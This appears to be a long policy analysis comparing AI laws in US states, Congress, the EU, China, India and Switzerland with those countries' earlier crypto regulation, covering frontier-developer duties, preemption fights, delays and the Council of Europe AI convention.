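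Crypto, data protection and early internet law lead to different predictions about what would happen if, say, Chile passed an AI law similar to the EU's. Crypto suggests that the law would have little effect on foreign developers unless Chile could cut off something they needed, and that a later government might reverse it. If AI regulation followed the data-protection model, the law would survive and developers would publish the required documents, but the regulator would seldom punish anyone. If it followed early internet law, the main question would be whether Chilean courts could order app stores and internet providers to block a service.

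File sharing is probably the best precedent for regulating open-weight models. American courts shut down Napster in 2001 and ruled against its successor Grokster in 2005, but people kept swapping songs. Piracy became less attractive once legal services were cheap and convenient. Cheap hosted AI could likewise keep most ordinary users away from unregulated copies, but it wouldn't tempt someone who wants a model without safeguards.

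## State AI laws and the attempt to override them in the United States

American states started passing broad AI laws in 2024. Congress has debated overriding them since May 2025 but has not yet done so. California's law on companies that train frontier models has applied since January 2026. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as a Colorado law on automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

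### California's law and New York's near copy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which mostly makes companies publish safety plans and follow them. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups among SB 53's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents.

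The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, roughly what 30,000 H100 chips can do in three months. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes only a few causes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

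Under SB 53, a company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and breaks the law if it doesn't follow them.

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, often word for word.

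| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
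| Who can change the details | The legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Together, the two texts contain about fourteen main duties. Ten appear in both, if incident reporting counts as a match despite the different deadlines. Only California protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous channel for their complaints, while only New York makes large developers file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The overlap is 71 percent, just short of the 75 percent needed to count as convergence. Leaving out the whistleblower rules, which belong to California's labour code, raises it to 83 percent. A company that follows California's rules and reports incidents within 72 hours has done most of what New York requires.

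No outside body pushed New York to align its law with California's. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the alignment a remarkably fast case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead. The final amendment to New York's RAISE Act came six months after California's SB 53, whereas California took eleven years to build on New York's crypto licence. Federal hostility to state AI laws may have helped, because states with matching laws are harder to accuse of creating a patchwork. Hochul called the law a "unified benchmark" for leading technology states, in a statement quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

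Illinois has since passed a law based on the other two. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says the Illinois law is the first to require third-party audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of that consensus.

The laws could still diverge. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office is also part of the department that wrote the BitLicense, which was known for being strict.

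### Colorado repeals a law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act covered "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. If a bank in Denver had used software to score loan applicants, the software's developer would have had to tell the bank about known risks of discrimination. The bank would have had to assess those risks regularly, tell applicants about the software, and give anyone it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal to a person. Each violation could have cost up to $20,000.

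Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to the end of June, and in April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. On 14 May the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing on the results AI systems produce rather than on the technology. The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October on the detailed rules.

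Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. The suspension has had no practical effect so far, because Colorado's first law never took effect and its second is not yet in force.

Colorado is a counterexample to the pattern in the crypto cases, which suggested that a statute is harder to undo than an agency's notice. Its legislature dropped a landmark AI statute within two years, without waiting for a court to rule, most likely because the act had not begun to apply. Few companies had finished paying to comply with it, and no rejected applicant had used the right to appeal, so the act had critics but hardly any beneficiaries. If so, an AI law is most vulnerable between its signing and its start date, and a long delay meant to give companies time to prepare also gives them time to lobby.

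### From a ten-year ban to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, without setting federal rules in their place. Some Republican governors and senators objected, partly because the ban could have blocked state laws on child safety and on imitations of singers' voices. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

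President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding. The order also called for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to consider steps that might displace state rules, and for White House advisers to draft legislation.

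The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026. In July the administration published a proposal aimed at state laws that it thought imposed an ideology on AI systems. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

The order doesn't seem to have discouraged states from regulating frontier developers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois went ahead with its own regulation the following year. Colorado did retreat, but it had first postponed its law in August 2025, four months before the order, and it was also under pressure from xAI's lawsuit and industry lobbying.

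### Why an order can't override a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by issuing a regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government's own staff, so Trump's order left California's law intact, and the law took effect in January 2026 as planned.

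The president can still use an order to achieve some of what a statute would. He can direct government lawyers to sue and steer grants where Congress left agencies some discretion over who gets the money. An order also takes effect at once, without needing 60 votes in the Senate. But it can't create a federal duty of care for AI developers, and the next president can quickly revoke it.

Lawsuits are also a slow and uncertain way to remove state laws. The administration can argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Free speech may be a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and misinformation.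 A company could say that a compulsory safety framework likewise forces it to speak on a controversial subject, though a report on how it protects its model weights is much more factual than one on how it defines hate speech.

The SEC could reverse its crypto policy within weeks in 2025 because it had set that policy itself, whereas Trump's order targets state AI laws.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

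Only Congress can directly settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made another attempt by publishing a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years. Development meant everything a developer does before releasing a model. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws, such as those against fraud. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay licensed outside auditors to check them twice a year. These duties would also have lapsed after three years, so Congress would have had to revisit the subject by about 2029.

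According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. The House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

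The two sponsors came back on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its override covers only three kinds of duty on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. California's law on training data would probably survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no expiry date for the override.

The July bill's federal duties are heavier than the states' in several ways. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the largest would face continuous outside assessment. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas California caps them at $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or up to 90 days on a full finding, with the option to renew the 90-day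 suspension.

The bill also measures size differently. Its main duties apply to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million. A start-up with $2 billion in such spending and $200 million in annual revenue would face those duties, but not the main ones in California and New York.

Senators were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state laws. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text by mid-September.

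Between May 2025 and July 2026, the House proposals went from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, with nothing in exchange, to an override of three duties in exchange for stricter federal ones.

### The case for one rule and the case for fifty

Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Trahan's office adds that the federal government is better placed to run transparency and auditing standards. Obernolte's office says a single standard also gives developers "clear rules of the road" and prevents a patchwork of state laws.

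Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June override a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that it would turn today's minimum into a maximum, and that states have protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

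The bills apply the patchwork argument to the wrong laws. Frontier-developer rules are the most uniform part of American AI law, since New York and Illinois both built on California's. Rules on how businesses use AI vary much more. Colorado regulates automated decisions, and since October Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. Both the June draft and the July bill would leave most rules of that kind in place, so an employer with staff in twenty states would still need legal advice on each state's rules.

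Supporters of the bills have a better argument about the future. Illinois has already added audits, New York can add duties by regulation, and a fourth or fifth state might not follow the existing laws as closely. A catastrophic incident would also be unlikely to affect only the state whose law the developer had broken.

Carson's point about the maximum is strongest for the same reason. As currently written, the federal rules would be tougher than the states', so an immediate override would not weaken protection much, provided the federal government enforced its rules. Protection would weaken later if models changed and Congress didn't respond. Even some conservatives see merit in what the states have done. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

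### Congress after the midterms

Like the crypto trading bill, the FRONTIER Act expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the election, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The first prediction is safer. Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, but they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. A trade is possible in theory, since Trump wants the state laws overridden and most Democrats would want strict federal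 duties in return.

Democrats have little reason to hurry to agree to a federal override of state AI laws, because California and New York have already given them most of what they want. Three large states with Democratic governors have passed laws on frontier AI, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that these may become a national standard in practice, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rule everywhere. Republicans could give Democrats more reason to agree by offering something no state can provide, such as tests by federal experts with access to classified information about weapons.

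### Would Congress leave the states a role?

The first federal stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, came about ten years after New York's BitLicense. The same gap after California's SB 53 would put a federal AI law in 2035. Congress has moved faster on AI, with a detailed bipartisan bill less than ten months after SB 53. But the crypto trading bill also had support from both parties and passed the House easily before it stalled in the Senate.

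The GENIUS Act lets smaller stablecoin issuers stay under state regulators. Dividing oversight by company size would make little sense for frontier AI, because hardly any small companies develop it. The two House bills instead divide oversight by subject. The federal government would regulate how companies develop models, and the states would regulate how people use them.

The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal rules. They would enforce standards they couldn't write, a smaller role than the stablecoin law gives state regulators. This role would still be useful because a state could bring a case that an industry-friendly administration preferred to ignore.

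New York's AI law lets its new office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. A developer would then follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of each report. This would avoid duplicate requirements without a federal override, but it applies only to incident reports and only if the office agrees.

The biggest difference from crypto is that AI has no federal gatekeeper. A Wyoming bank needed an account at the Federal Reserve, and Custodia's case showed that a state charter was much less useful without one. A frontier developer needs no comparable federal permission to sell its model to Americans. A lenient state also can't attract developers with easier rules, as Wyoming tried to do with crypto banks, because the RAISE Act covers any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York.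 A company that moved its headquarters to Texas could still have to report incidents to New York. Competition between states is therefore less likely to weaken frontier rules than it was to weaken the requirements for bank charters, and a strict state can set rules for the whole country until a court or Congress stops it.

That gives opponents of state laws a stronger motive to seek an override than they had in crypto, where the Fed could contain Wyoming by refusing an account. It also makes a simple override harder to pass because, as with the 2025 ban, no federal regulator would take over when the state laws lapsed. In a more plausible bargain, Congress would first create a gatekeeper with something like the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model, and the states would give up their frontier rules but keep the right to sue and to regulate use. New York and California would be giving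 up laws they had only just started to enforce, so they would probably hold out for a federal office with its own budget and staff.

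## AI rules in the European Union, China, India and Switzerland

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a single AI law for its whole territory. China, India and Switzerland have no general AI law, for different reasons. All four also have long records on crypto, which can be used to test whether a government applies the same regulatory style to any new technology. If it does, someone who knew only its crypto policy should have been able to guess its AI policy.

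| | Main AI rules in force in December 2026 | Last change of course | Who can block the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Nine bans, duties on general-purpose models, labelling | Postponed its high-risk duties, July 2026 | Parliament, or a large enough minority of governments |
| China | Filing, security assessment, labelling | Dropped a general AI law from its legislative plan, 2025 | Nobody outside the Communist Party leadership |
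| India | Labelling, general laws, voluntary guidelines | Made labelling compulsory, February 2026 | Courts for ministry rules, the cabinet for a new law |
| Switzerland | General laws, above all on data protection | Decided against a general AI law, February 2025 | Parliament, or voters in a referendum |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, attaches duties to others and leaves most alone. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped from the internet. The ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

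High-risk uses are legal but carry the heaviest duties, which apply from December 2027. For example, the developer of software that ranks job applicants will have to look for foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the software so that a person can overrule it. A company in Lyon that buys the software will have to put a trained employee in charge of it and tell applicants about its use. Public bodies, and banks that score borrowers, will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

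Labelling duties began in August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally say that it is one.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes a code that turns these duties into specific measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

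The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected Europe and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

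### Sixteen more months

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, its main reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
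| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national test scheme for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both had to agree to the package. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In the Council, four governments that together represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law. The package took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. If the EU had deadlocked, the strict rules would have started on time, whereas deadlock in India leaves the country without a crypto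 law.

Lawmakers also rejected one of the Commission's proposals, which would have ended a registration requirement. A developer who decides that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in an EU database.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original law demands too much and that the changes, which she calls "more cosmetic than real", mainly gave the EU more time. That is a fair description of what happened to the hiring and credit rules, whose content hardly changed. But makers of AI-enabled machinery got lasting relief, because most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to their products.

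The delay will also have lasting effects. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its developer doesn't significantly change the design. Developers therefore have a reason to launch just before the deadline. Software that needs frequent redesign won't keep this exemption for long, but a simple scoring tool might keep it for years.

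The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, started on schedule. The difference probably arose because a MiCA licence opened 27 markets to an exchange, which gave many companies a reason to want the law to begin. A developer of hiring software can already sell across the EU, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would add costs without bringing it new customers. Colorado's legislature heard from similar companies before it repealed its own AI act.

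### Do companies apply the AI Act abroad?

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to spread, either because companies find it easier to follow them everywhere or because other governments copy them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* notes that EU officials now deliberately count on it.

The most quoted evidence for AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the AI Act, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU, according to *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026). That is only about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample, because just 13 percent of all the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cited the Act. Many of the 96 sell in Europe and have to follow the Act there. A company can also cite a law in its annual report without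 applying it to customers outside the EU.

Privacy law shows how companies can limit a European rule to Europe. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites treated visitors from different countries. Visits from Germany and Spain triggered about half as many connections to tracking companies as visits from outside the EU. Only 28 percent of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country, and many others showed one mainly to Europeans. The study calls this a "Brussels shield" because the law protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

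AI companies can limit some duties, but not others, to the countries that impose them. They can easily show a label only to users in Europe, as they can with a cookie banner. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities or filters its training data to meet EU rules will usually sell the same model everywhere. The EU's duties on general-purpose models are therefore more likely to spread than its labelling rules.

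Some governments have borrowed from the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also singles out "high-impact" uses and requires labels. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so companies have far less reason to fear it.

### Which products stay out of Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest EU rate, at about 26 percent. The researchers used public statements and other sources to judge the most likely cause, and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and missing releases across the two markets to regulation.

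Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially its rules on using personal data for training. Britain's privacy law is broadly similar to the EU's, so part of the difference between them probably comes from enforcement. GovAI links the difference to stricter enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model, but this is weak evidence about future delays because the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

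The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies kept a publicly released model out of the EU or Britain. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

GovAI counted models, so its figures leave out features built on top of them. TechRepublic reported in April 2025 that Google's AI search summaries had reached only eight member states, nine months after reaching the United States. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer its new Siri AI assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that Apple says would force it to give rival assistants deep access to people's phones. A Commission spokesman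 replied that Apple had failed to develop a compliant solution, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. Apple still planned to offer the assistant on Macs in the EU, so its objection concerned the rules for phones and tablets rather than AI as such.

The delayed models and Siri AI show that a European company can lose access to an AI product because of a law that hardly mentions AI, but they don't show what the AI Act will do.

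### How China decides which chatbots the public can use

China regulates AI mostly through agency measures, as it does crypto. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, leads the work. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on deepfakes in January 2023 and those on generative AI in August 2023.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to assess its security and file the model with the regulator. Filing works much like a licence, because the company has to wait for approval before launching. The company gives the provincial office its test results, an account of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials there try out the model before passing the application to Beijing. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services.

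A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic hatred to copyright infringement. Testers draw a sample of 1,000, and the model must answer at least 900 acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate list of questions it should not answer. A third list contains sensitive but legitimate questions on topics such as Chinese history and the political system. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

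App stores help to enforce the filing rules. Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store because of them, Fritz and Giardini report.

Labelling rules followed in September 2025. AI-generated pictures, video, sound and text need a label that people can notice, and files need a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader declares that they used AI, the platform marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated.

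The EU and China both regulate labelling and discrimination, but a company could not use one compliance programme for both. Fritz and Giardini compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph before China adopted its labelling rules. China's discrimination rules required chatbot providers to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and recommendation services to avoid unfair pricing, while the EU's banned social scoring and required developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. China also required content moderation where the EU required human oversight.

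### Why China bans crypto and promotes AI

Chinese regulators have loosened AI rules to help the industry, which they never did for crypto trading. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version that July required effective steps to improve data quality, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research that doesn't reach the public. The government also listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Instead, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for state support for AI research and better monitoring of risks.

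One explanation for China's opposite policies on AI and bitcoin mining is economic. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in August 2025 it called for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027. The planning agency opposed bitcoin mining on the grounds that it used a lot of power and added little to the economy. The same agency jointly issued the 2023 AI rules, so differing outlooks between two ministries can't explain the opposite policies.

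Another explanation is that Beijing would promote any technology its agencies could supervise. A chatbot company in Hangzhou has an office, a filing and a list of blocked words, and officials can shut down its service within hours, but people can use a stablecoin to move savings abroad without a bank noticing.

Open-weight models help separate the two explanations. Chinese companies publish some of the world's best downloadable models, and officials lose control of a model once people have copies. A government that cared mainly about control would probably have stopped this. Beijing has allowed it, which suggests it values the industry enough to accept some loss of control. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most Chinese people still use hosted chatbots, which the regulator can supervise.

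### Has India chosen not to legislate?

India has no general AI law. In November 2025 its technology ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which conclude that the country doesn't need one at present because existing laws cover most of the risks. For example, criminal law covers AI-assisted fraud, and consumer law covers faulty AI products. India's data protection act will also cover personal data in AI systems, but its main duties don't apply until May 2027. The guidelines are voluntary. They recommend a group of officials to coordinate ministries, a database of AI incidents and more work by the country's AI Safety Institute.

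The guidelines' seven principles, one of which is "innovation over restraint", come from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which wants Parliament to keep crypto illegitimate. The bank sees crypto as a threat to the rupee but hopes AI will help banks catch fraud and lend to people without a credit history.

Labelling is the main exception to the voluntary approach. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated pictures, video and sound and attach permanent metadata where technically possible. They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36.

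These are ministry rules under an older internet law, so a court could annul them. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment to the same rules that would have let a government unit label online news about the government as false. One of its grounds was proportionality, the principle on which the Reserve Bank's crypto circular was struck down in 2020. A label on a synthetic video restricts speech much less than an official verdict on the news, so the labelling duty would probably survive. The three-hour deadline looks more vulnerable, because it gives a platform little time to question an order.

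Whether India's lack of an AI law counts as paralysis depends on whether the telecoms regulator's view or that of the ministry in charge matters. In July 2023 the regulator called for a statutory AI authority and binding duties on high-risk uses. More than three years later India has neither, so under the three-year test alone it would have been in paralysis since July 2026. But paralysis also requires officials to agree that the present position is unsatisfactory, and the ministry has said in writing that it is adequate.

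The ministry took a while to settle on that view. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory, of doubtful legal force, telling large platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models to Indians. Investors and start-ups protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that required no permission.

India seems to have chosen its position since then, though only provisionally. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties. This would require a change to the Copyright Act, so the government may end up legislating on one problem at a time. On crypto, by contrast, ministers are avoiding a choice between a ban and a licensing law.

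### Switzerland's plan and its later date

In February 2025, Switzerland's Federal Council decided to adopt the Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty, rather than copy the AI Act. It plans to change existing laws sector by sector where the treaty requires it, with general rules only for subjects that affect fundamental rights across sectors, such as data protection. Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation* explains that the government wants to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning burdens on Swiss companies that their EU competitors would not face.

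Until the new rules arrive, general Swiss law applies. Under the Data Protection Act, a company must tell a customer if a computer alone has made a decision that significantly affects her, such as refusing a loan, and she can ask for a person to review it. FINMA, the financial supervisor, told banks in December 2024 to keep an inventory of their AI systems and manage the risks.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gives the end of 2026 as the date for putting an AI bill out for public consultation. The Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, moves the consultation to spring 2027. The bill is to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

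A delay of a few months is minor, but several steps remain. A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. The government then revises the bill and sends it to parliament, and 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on what parliament passes. Switzerland's proposal to replace the fintech licence went out for consultation in late 2025 and is not due in parliament until 2027. If the AI bill moves at a similar speed, Switzerland will still have no AI law in February 2028, three years after the government decided it needed one.

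In the meantime the government is encouraging industries to regulate themselves. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a meeting where media and energy companies discussed voluntary commitments and codes of ethics, partly because legislation takes years. The communications office has since published a guide with sample clauses that companies can copy into a code of conduct. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the AI Act regardless of Swiss law, so the gap matters most for public services and for companies that serve only Swiss customers.

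### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened its AI convention for signature, including to countries outside Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed, which makes the convention the closest thing to a common binding rule on AI.

By late October 2026 the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China and India had not signed. The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members.

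The convention requires countries to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries need rules on transparency, equality and privacy, a way for people to complain, and a process for assessing risks. The convention doesn't ban any use of AI and only requires countries to consider whether they need bans. They can exempt national security.

Countries must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each country can either apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will meet its obligations regarding companies through the AI Act, so its ratification created no new duties for developers in the EU.

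A country that stays out of the Council of Europe's AI convention loses almost nothing. Its banks face no extra checks, its companies keep their customers and its tax office misses no data. A conference of the members will review how countries apply the convention, but it can't fine anyone. The Council's older treaty on cybercrime has attracted more than 75 countries, partly because members help one another obtain electronic evidence from abroad, but the AI convention has no comparable benefit.

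The convention would be a weak common rule even if everyone joined, because it sets aims and leaves the duties to national law. Switzerland and the EU could both comply fully and still require different paperwork from the same company. The convention may help in smaller ways. A Swiss minister who wants an AI bill can cite a signed treaty, and countries that start from the same aims may find it easier to recognise each other's rules later.

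Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, hoping that the American midterms have weakened Donald Trump's opposition.

### How well did the crypto record predict AI policy?

The prediction can be wrong about the legal form a government uses for AI, its attitude to the industry, or how often it changes course. The table gives one point for each of these that matches the government's crypto policy.

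| | Legal form | Attitude to the industry | Steadiness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Match | Match | Miss | 2 of 3 |
| China | Match | Miss | Miss | 1 of 3 |
| India | Match | Miss | Match | 2 of 3 |
| Switzerland | Match | Match | Match | 3 of 3 |

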